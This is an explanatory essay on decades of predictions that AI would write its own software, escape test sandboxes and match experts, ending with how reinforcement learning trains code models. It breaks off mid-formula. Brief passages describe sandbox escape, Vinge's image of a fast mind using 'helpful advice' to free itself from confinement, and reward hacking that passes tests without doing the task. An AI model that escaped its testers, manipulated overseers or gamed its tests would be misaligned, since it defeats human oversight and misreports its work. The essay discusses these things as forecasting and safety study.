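# Predictions that AI would teach itself to code, escape its test environments and match experts: why they seemed extreme and how they have fared

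## What was predicted, and how to tell whether it came true

Since the 1960s, a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would improve its own software, escape the computing environments where people test it, and equal human experts in one field after another. They often gave a date and usually made a large claim about what would follow. The best-known dates run from 2000 to about 2033, so some have passed and the rest are close.

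The software claim is that an AI system could do the work of the programmers and researchers who build AI systems. It could then help make a better version of itself, which would do that work even better. Escape means that a system under test reaches computers or networks that its testers meant to keep it from. The claim about expertise is the broadest and vaguest, since "matching an expert" can mean passing the expert's exam, doing one of the expert's tasks or holding down the expert's job. The claims partly overlap, because designing AI is expert work and a machine that matched experts at everything would match them at that too. But a system could write excellent software without escaping, or escape through a misconfigured network without being very capable.

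The early predictions were about machines that did not yet exist, and their terms were looser than today's. Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to turn an input (often text) into an output. A computer sets the weights through training. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far off each output was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why developers guard them. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems.

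By itself, a model only produces output. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop, sometimes for hours. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Because an agent's commands have real effects, developers test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems so that whatever runs inside cannot affect them. A sandbox escape can be as simple as a single command that reaches a network the testers believed was closed.

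A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic tests that check each solution. Researchers can use benchmarks to check claims that a model matches experts, but only on the tasks included. For example, a model may outscore doctors on a medical exam, but the exam leaves out much of a doctor's work.

### The early statements

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) shaped most of the later predictions. In it, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that only equalled experts in most fields would not meet this definition. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected an "intelligence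 explosion" to follow, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better ones.

Good thought the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would also have to handle ordinary language very well. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

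Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, made what is probably the best-known dated prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "Singularity" for the point at which this happens and existing models of the future stop working. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

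Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to bringing about smarter-than-human AI, published his first calculation in 1996, at seventeen. Computing power was doubling every eighteen months. If machines took over the research, he reasoned, each doubling would take eighteen months of *their* time, and since every doubling also made them think twice as fast, the calendar wait would halve at each step: eighteen months, nine, four and a half, and so on. However many steps one adds, the total never exceeds three years:

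1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3

In *Nanotechnology*, an email of 28 November, Yudkowsky (1996) estimated that the human brain performs 10^17 operations per second and that the computers of the day performed 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, so machines would match the brain's speed in about 2021 or 2022. Adding three years gives his answer, "approximately 2025".

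The year 2021 comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced its first publication on 18 November 1996, but a reader commenting on a *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than 2000, so the figure may come from a revision. In the passage quoted by Papworth (2005) in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, 2021 seems to be the year computers match the brain, with runaway progress still to come. Later lists tend to leave out that distinction. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue by a group that studies AI forecasting, records the prediction as a singularity in 2021.

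It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, since he called his arguments "totally implausible" in the same email. The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied on 16 November 1996 that faster hardware alone would more than make up for any such difficulty.

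By 1999 Yudkowsky was thinking more about software. In a mailing-list post of 24 November 1999, he said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The rewritten, more intelligent version would then rewrite itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for completing the project, and preferably 2005. He said this was "not the most likely date" but a deadline, chosen because he feared that nanotechnological war would otherwise come first. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

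The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, working mostly from hardware trends, according to AI Impacts. He predicted the singularity for 2045 and repeated both dates in 2024. His dates put sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, whereas Vinge had expected very little time between them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which deals mainly with what a superhuman machine might do and how people might keep control of it. His prediction of when to expect one comes from an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), which made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2008, according to AI Impacts, he qualified this by putting the chance at no more than 50%.

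| Year | Author | What would exist | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | 2000 | More probable than not |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2023 in the abstract, 2005 to 2030 in the text | "Surprised" otherwise |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | Runaway growth in computing power | About 2025 | Called his own argument implausible |
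| 1997 | Bostrom | Superhuman AI | About 2033 | Even odds at most (added in 2008) |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | A seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | A target for a project |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, in AI Impacts' list | Human-level AI | 2029 | A single date, no probability |

Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky (in 1996) all relied on the same trend in computer hardware, so their rough agreement on the decades around 2025 is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. None of their dates is for escape, which any of them who discussed it expected to happen once the machine was clever enough.

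### Capability, date, route and consequence

A prediction of this sort combines up to four claims, and some can come true while others fail. It gives a capability (what the machine will be able to do) and a date, and usually also a route (how the capability will arrive) and a consequence (what the capability will then do to the world). Vinge was fairly specific about all four, so his forecast is a good one to examine claim by claim.

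Whether Vinge's prediction has failed depends on which of his statements is used. The anonymous compiler of Boys Who Cried AI, an online ledger of AI predictions, uses the thirty years given in the abstract and marks the prediction as failed in 2023. That is a fair reading of the abstract, but Vinge gave the years 2005 and 2030 specifically to remove ambiguity about the date, and he repeated and stood by them in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Under that fuller statement, the prediction is still open in December 2026.

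The prediction about capability seems partly right, but it is harder to judge because people mean different things by "superhuman". Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, from a strong form that differs from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's. Frontier models fit neither description well. They work far faster than people and surpass most experts on some problems with checkable answers, but they still make mistakes that few people would make. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He has a commercial interest in that claim, and it is false by Good's definition, which requires the machine to surpass everyone at everything.

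Vinge was mostly wrong about the route. He listed four: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence with tools and interfaces was very likely a "much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Pure AI arrived first, as neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. He had high hopes for the internet as a joint human and machine intelligence, but it mattered largely as the place where developers found that text.

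The consequence Vinge predicted, the end of the human era, has not happened. People still run the governments and the companies, including the companies that make the models. His milder prediction, that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs in the years beforehand, is much closer to what frontier models have begun to do.

Good, by contrast, was wrong about the date by at least a quarter of a century but remarkably close about the route. Radio transmitters aside, he predicted a very large neural network, good with language and educated partly by reinforcement. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan expected a seed AI to need a great deal of "original, brilliant coding". He doubted that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, though that is roughly how developers went on to build frontier models. His view of AI as a programmer has held up well. He called source code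 "the natural domain of AI" and thought AI should first prove useful as a programmer's assistant, beginning with debugging.

Good was wrong about the date but right about the route, so our verdict on his prediction depends on which one we check. The route matters in practice because methods of control depend on it. Programmers could in principle read through a seed AI that they had written themselves, but they cannot read a frontier model's weights in the same way.

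### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

The early statements also differ in kind, and it is easy to judge one kind by the rules for another. A *forecast* gives a probability and a date. Good's statement comes close, since "more probable than not" means above 50%. If an event never happens, a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance made a much larger error than one who gave it 55%. A single forecast is seldom enough to tell poor judgement from bad luck. That takes many forecasts from the same person, to check whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has a date but no probability, so a reader has to guess how wrong he would be if it arrived in 2032.

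A *scenario* describes one possible course of events, step by step, and each added step makes the whole less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Most detailed scenarios will therefore be false as a whole even when their authors have judged every step well, so pointing to a wrong detail is a weak criticism. Showing that the mechanism driving the scenario does not work, or that the steps came in an order that breaks the chain of causes, is a much stronger one. Boys Who Cried AI lists the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* among the dated forecasts, as a claim that superintelligence will have arrived by the end of 2027.

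A *warning* is a claim that something could happen, often under stated conditions. Vinge gave one about confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He gave no date or probability. One well-documented case is enough to confirm a warning, but years without one prove little if the conditions never arose. A warning fails if the conditions arise repeatedly and nothing follows, or if someone shows that the mechanism cannot work. The usual weakness of a warning is that "could" covers both a one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. People may also act on a warning. If a laboratory secures its sandbox better because of one, an escape becomes less likely and the warning then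 looks needless.

The four parts also help in judging predictions of escape. If an agent that thinks no faster than its testers left a sandbox through a badly configured network, that would confirm the broad warning that confinement can fail. It would provide little evidence about the route Vinge described, in which a far faster mind talks its way out.

Yudkowsky's date of 2010 is none of these. Armstrong and Sotala, two researchers who analysed a large collection of AI predictions, distinguish timeline predictions from plans for building an AI and from general claims about how AIs will behave. By that distinction, the 2010 date is part of a plan, and the fair criticism is that nobody built the AI, not that Yudkowsky misjudged when somebody would.

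## Why these predictions sounded extreme

By the time Vinge and Yudkowsky published their predicted dates, AI researchers had already made similar predictions that proved badly wrong, so anyone who remembered the 1960s had reason to be wary before hearing the new arguments. Other doubts concerned computers themselves, human skills that nobody can put into words, and the people making the predictions. Doubts about whether AI could gain a capability are easily confused with doubts about when it would, or about the person predicting it.

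### Missed dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. About two years before the predictions fell due, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's date.

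Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People usually cite a 1965 book for it. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and finds it milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

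The most quoted prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder, is even less reliably sourced. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. But Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Good kept changing his predicted date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

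Governments lost patience with AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no computer had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In Britain, a 1973 report by James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The cuts did not affect the whole field equally, and one historian of AI counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Still, Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The predictions of the 1990s therefore reached a profession that had learned to avoid such claims.

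Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from other people. About a third of the experts, and a slightly larger share of the others, expected it 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence for the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

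Armstrong and Sotala's explanation was that people judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and AI forecasters almost never do. Estimating how long known work will take is also much easier than predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2012. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved, and nobody took the lack of a date as a sign that no proof existed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, which means it could come earlier than expected as well as later.

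Muehlhauser is more cautious about drawing conclusions from the collection. About 70% of the 65 forecasts he classified came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had ties to the futurists, so the sample may partly reflect whom they knew. It may also leave out many early sceptics, who had less reason to publish a date. When Minsky bet in 1961 that an existing computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" The record is also hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019) later found, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge.

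Suppose that all the famous dates really were failures. A small calculation shows how little that says about the capability. Imagine someone in 1960 who gives even odds to two views. On one, no machine will ever match people. On the other, a machine will do so at some point in the next hundred years, with every year equally likely. Twenty years pass and nothing happens. The "never" view gave this outcome a probability of 1, and the other view gave it 0.8, so by Bayes' rule the probability of "never" rises from 50% to

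1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56%

Those twenty years without success would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had been 90% sure of success by 1980. A missed date is therefore strong evidence that the forecaster misjudged the difficulty, but weak evidence that the thing cannot be done. Sixty years without success would raise the probability of "never" to about 71%, which is a real change, but it comes from the length of the wait and not from the number of missed predictions. If ten people all predict 1980, their ten failures reflect the same observation, that success had not come by then.

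The record of past predictions also makes optimists look worse than pessimists. A prediction that a machine will be built by 1980 can fail in 1980, but a prediction that it will never be built can fail only once someone builds it. Until then, a list of failed predictions about the machine will contain only optimistic ones, whether it is one year away or impossible. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that forecasters also err by being too conservative, predicting faster trains and overlooking the aeroplane.

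### Machines that only follow orders

An older objection dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." If that holds for every computer, a program can write only software that its programmers already knew how to specify, and it will leave a test environment only if somebody has, in effect, told it to.

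Turing (1950) gave three replies to Lovelace. He thought she was describing the evidence she had about one machine, and had not shown that every machine must be like it. He also said that machines often surprised him, because a person who knows the instructions does not automatically know everything that follows from them. Finally, he had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from its earlier ones.

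His third reply was that a machine could learn. He suggested writing a simple program modeled on a child's mind rather than an adult's, then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He said the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

The reply about surprise is the weakest. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* criticises Turing for replacing the question of whether a machine can originate something with the question of whether it can surprise someone. A thrown die can surprise people without originating anything. The reply about learning holds up much better, since developers now train AI models instead of writing out their rules. Lovelace's sentence is still true of the training procedure, but not of what the network learns from it. Turing also expected machines to modify their own programs after observing the results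 of their behaviour, and called this a possibility of "the near future".

An agent escapes its testers' control when it does something they did not foresee, even if the action was not original in Lovelace's sense.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, hired Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus argued that the early researchers kept missing their dates because people handle information in ways that a digital computer cannot copy. People stay dimly aware of a whole situation without listing its parts, tell what is essential from what is incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. A programmer who tries to write these skills down as rules needs further rules for deciding when the first ones apply, and then more rules for those.

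On this view, AI would succeed quickly on tidy problems and then stall. Dreyfus found that pattern in game playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but high-quality translation was still far off.

Turing had already considered a version of this argument. He agreed that nobody can write a rule for every circumstance, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together, but he denied that this made people different from machines. Natural laws may govern a person's behaviour even if nobody could write them down as instructions, and a machine could work the same way.

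AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's report. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that it had revived an "old game" of inventing curious arguments about AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) think that people in 1965 had good reasons to ignore Dreyfus, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts. They also think he was largely right, for the right reasons.

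Hubert Dreyfus wrongly treated a difficulty as a limit. He wrote that progress on the harder skills would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. Neural networks running on ordinary digital computers later learned many of those skills from examples. In an essay from the 1980s, he and his brother described two rival schools of AI, one that used logic and symbols and another that used simulated neurons and learning. His objections applied most strongly to the logical school.

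His argument was therefore sound against the approach most researchers were taking in 1965, and it gave a fair reason to expect delay, but it did not show that every other approach would fail. Muehlhauser (2016) suggests that it is generally easier to forecast a capability than the technical method that will achieve it, because people have stronger incentives to get a result than to use a particular method.

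*Moravec's paradox* is the related observation that tasks people find hard, such as algebra, can be easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as picking up a toy, can be very hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the evidence in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot-control programs did much worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing completely.

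Researchers had trusted their own sense of what was difficult. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". Armstrong and colleagues find the plan reasonable for its time. Computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people had managed, so researchers had little reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder.

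In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec argues that computers do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, whereas human calculation is laborious. People have the advantage in vision. On a computer that carried out a million instructions a second, a single image filled the memory and a serious analysis took hours, while human vision did far more elaborate work many times a second. He thought this gap was temporary. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he estimated that a $10,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by about 2020 or 2030.

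Moravec's paradox gives reason to expect that computers will do well at programming and mathematics before they can clean a house. Moravec (2000) expected people to still be doing construction, repair and cleaning after computers had automated most office-type information work. Later events fit this order fairly well. Levermore (2023) compared expert forecasts from a 2016 survey with progress since then, and judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in coding and text generation and more slowly in robotics. Progress in game playing was also slower than expected, which does not fit the pattern. Even so, a robot's clumsiness with blocks was poor evidence about how well computers would one day write software.

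### Science fiction and self-interest

The predictions resembled science fiction, which Vinge himself wrote. Stories about machines turning on their makers were familiar long before sandboxes existed, and AI researchers had professional reasons to distance themselves from them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability" and therefore close to crackpottery. When researchers met in 2009 to discuss how much autonomy machines might gain, the *New York Times* summed up their view as "we are a long way from Hal", referring to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

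A prediction's resemblance to fiction is very weak evidence for or against it. Novelists choose events for drama, and they have written about submarines and moon landings as well as things that never happened. The resemblance does explain why listeners felt they could dismiss such a prediction without examining the mechanism behind it.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave a better argument in a February 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was too far off for him to work on productively. In a written answer that HuffPost republished, Ng added that nobody had landed on Mars yet and that AI was still very limited. Fortune (2016) reported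 that he told a conference the next year that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

Ng accepted that AI could turn evil. His argument depended on that being far off and on early work being useless. It was reasonable if the danger was "hundreds of years" away, but that figure was an expert's guess, and Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for distrusting such guesses apply to distant dates as much as to near ones. Only eleven years later, frontier models surpass most experts at some tasks. This makes Ng's comparison much less reassuring, although it does not show that AI will turn evil.

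Ng's analogy also assumes plenty of warning. Settlers would need to land and multiply for generations before Mars became crowded, so people could wait until the problem was visible. Good and Vinge thought that the last stage of AI development might be very quick, which would leave less warning. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop and the danger becomes obvious only five years ahead, a safeguard started at that point would arrive five years late.

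A more cynical reason for doubt is that people who make bold claims about AI often gain from them, and this was true well before today's AI companies existed. Patrick Winston, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Over the 1980s, annual sales of AI systems grew from a few million dollars to billions, mostly for "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

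If incentives matter this much, we should expect announcements to run ahead of working products and demonstrations to show the best cases, so there is good reason to look for outside evidence. Dreyfus, for example, checked a well-known scientist's claim that a geometry program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. He found that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300. The claim would have needed checking even if nobody had stood to gain from it.

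A motive makes a speaker less reliable, but it doesn't make the claim false. The same motive may lead a company that sells AI to overstate what its models can do and to understate how badly they behaved in a test. Vinge had novels to sell, but he wasn't selling AI.

### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed recent case for doubt. They accept much of what AI can do but dispute what will follow from it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. The phrase "normal technology" is meant to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

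Their prediction relies on the study of how inventions spread. Slides by Narayanan divide the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Some people adopt the product early, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and much later people and organisations change the way they work. Each stage takes time, and Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, since a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A course outline from Aalborg University summarises the forecast as gradual change over decades, during which existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor followed up with *AGI is not a milestone*, where they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. (AGI,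 or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most tasks.)

Models are therefore likely to do very well on tests for years before most workplaces look different. That delay would be a good reason to doubt a prediction of mass unemployment by a given date, but not to doubt that a model could pass the tests.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without continuing to do so, and that early slowness therefore doesn't show AI to be a normal technology. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for almost the opposite reasons. Readers can accept any one of the pair's description of current AI, their prediction and their recommendations without accepting the others. The description goes out of date fastest, because "current AI" meant much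 weaker models in April 2025 than it does in December 2026.

Slow adoption matters more for some of these predictions than for others. It matters most for expert work, where millions of employers, clients and regulators have to change what they do. It matters less for software that improves AI, because a laboratory can use its own new model at once, although it may run into other obstacles. It hardly matters for escape from test environments, which does not require anyone to adopt anything first.

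## AI that learns to write software

Turing and Yudkowsky both expected machines to write programs, but until recently attempts to automate programming produced little evidence for this prediction. Nearly all the evidence that AI can write useful software dates from after 2020.

### Why automatic programming looked remote

Researchers in *program synthesis* try to make computers write programs from descriptions of what the programs should do. In one approach, the computer tried possible programs, shortest first, until it found one that gave the right output for a set of example inputs. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. Suppose a small language has 50 symbols and any symbol can follow any other. There are about 312 million programs of five symbols, and a computer that checks a billion programs a second could try them all in a third of a second. Programs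 of ten symbols would take it about three years. Programs of twenty symbols, which is only a line or two of ordinary code, would take about 3 × 10^17 years. Researchers found ways to rule out programs that couldn't work early in the search, but this only let them find slightly longer programs.

Another approach derived the program from an exact logical statement of what it should do, which also proved the program correct. This worked for small textbook algorithms. But a person had to write the logical statement, and for larger programs that was about as hard as writing the program itself. The field's best-known product is probably Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types an example or two, such as the first name from a full name, and Excel works out a short rule that fills in the rest of the column.

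AI researchers were fairly optimistic about code in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey on when 32 AI "milestones" would become feasible. The survey team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The coding milestone was only to write short, readable Python for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the answers of 23 researchers who estimated its probability. Their median estimates were 8% within one year, 40% within five and 70% within ten, which implies even odds in about 2023. The ten-year estimates ranged from 5% to 100%.

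In the same table, the median forecast for a robot that can assemble IKEA furniture was a 50% chance within five years and a 90% chance within ten. This put furniture assembly before writing simple Python code. Moravec's paradox suggests the opposite order, and AI did learn to write code first.

OpenAI's 2021 model Codex could write short functions from a description of a few lines. That is roughly what the survey item required, so the milestone arrived around the date by which the researchers had given it a 40% chance of happening. Codex solved about 29% of 164 small test problems on its first attempt. It could process only a few thousand words at once, too few to cover a large program, and it often called functions that did not exist. A sceptic in 2021 could reasonably have said that writing a ten-line function has little to do with software engineering.

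### From imitating code to practising it

Code models start by imitating people. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text that includes a great deal of public code. Programmers often write a plain-English comment above a piece of code, so a model that gets good at predicting what follows such a comment has in effect learned to write code from a description. Nobody had to write down the rules of good programming, the step Dreyfus thought would defeat the early researchers.

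Imitation has a limit, because the model learns to produce what a person would probably have written next, including typical mistakes, and no one ever runs the code. Codex's results already suggested that models could do better. When OpenAI let it try each test problem 100 times, at least one attempt was right for about 70% of the problems, so it could often write a correct program, but not reliably.

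Reinforcement learning makes the correct attempts more common. The model receives a problem that comes with automatic tests and writes several attempts. A separate program runs each attempt, giving a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is

2 / 8 = 0.25

The training program subtracts this mean from each attempt's reward:

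passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

It then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the passing attempts and less likely to write the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. The two passes total +1.5 and the six failures total −1.5, so the adjustment moves probability from failures to successes. The cycle repeats over a very large number of problems.

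Under this rule a rare success counts for more than a common one. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets +0.875, but if seven pass, each gets just +0.125. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, the chance that any of eight attempts passes is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%

so most of the computing time goes to waste. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

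The same method works for agents. An agent's attempt is a long series of commands to read files, edit them and run the program, and the tests check only the final state of the project. The tests don't show directly which command caused a failure, but over many attempts, commands that tend to lead to success become more likely. This training took models from writing single functions to fixing bugs in programs with thousands of files.

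Automatic checking also explains why AI advanced in software before most other expert work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts code and mathematics with work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear. But software tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a model can sometimes earn the full reward without completing the task, which is called reward hacking.

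### Problems the model sets itself

Good problems with reliable tests take people a long time to write. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to have the model write them. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item. The input [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1] and then [2, 1]. Hiding any one of the parts makes a puzzle:

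- In *deduction*, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. Here [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 99] are both right.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program.

To make a deduction or abduction task, the model looks at some earlier tasks and writes a new program and input. The system then runs the program in a Python interpreter and discards the task if the program fails to run, uses unsafe operations or gives different outputs on different runs. Otherwise it records the output, so nobody has to write an answer key. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it.

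The same model then tries to solve the tasks. As the solver, it is rewarded for correct answers. As the setter, it receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. A task solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns the setter 0.75, while one solved in all eight earns nothing. This pushes the model to keep setting problems at the edge of its ability, where reinforcement learning works. The trained model did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

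Later systems extended the idea. R-Zero, also from 2025, uses two copies of a model, one to set mathematics problems and one to solve them. R-Zero has no interpreter to supply the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, a method that becomes less reliable as the problems get harder. In Self-play SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in December 2025, a model inserts bugs into real software projects and learns to fix them. The large developers publish little about how much they rely on these methods for their frontier models.

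"Teaching itself" is a fair description of this training in one respect, because after the start no person writes the problems or marks the answers. A chess program that learns by playing against itself is similar, with the rules of chess in place of the interpreter. But *Absolute Zero* starts from a model already trained on human writing and code, so its "zero data" refers only to the later stage. The researchers also chose the kinds of task and the rule for rewards, wrote the training program and provided the hardware.

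The result also differs from Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was to rewrite its own source code. During training, a separate program, not the model, changes the model's weights, and people decide when to run it. The model has no more insight into its weights than its developers have. Models now write parts of the software that trains their successors, but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

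### The length of task a model can finish

A score of 80% on a coding benchmark is hard to interpret for someone who has not seen the problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed a more intuitive measure, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

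METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is

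P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

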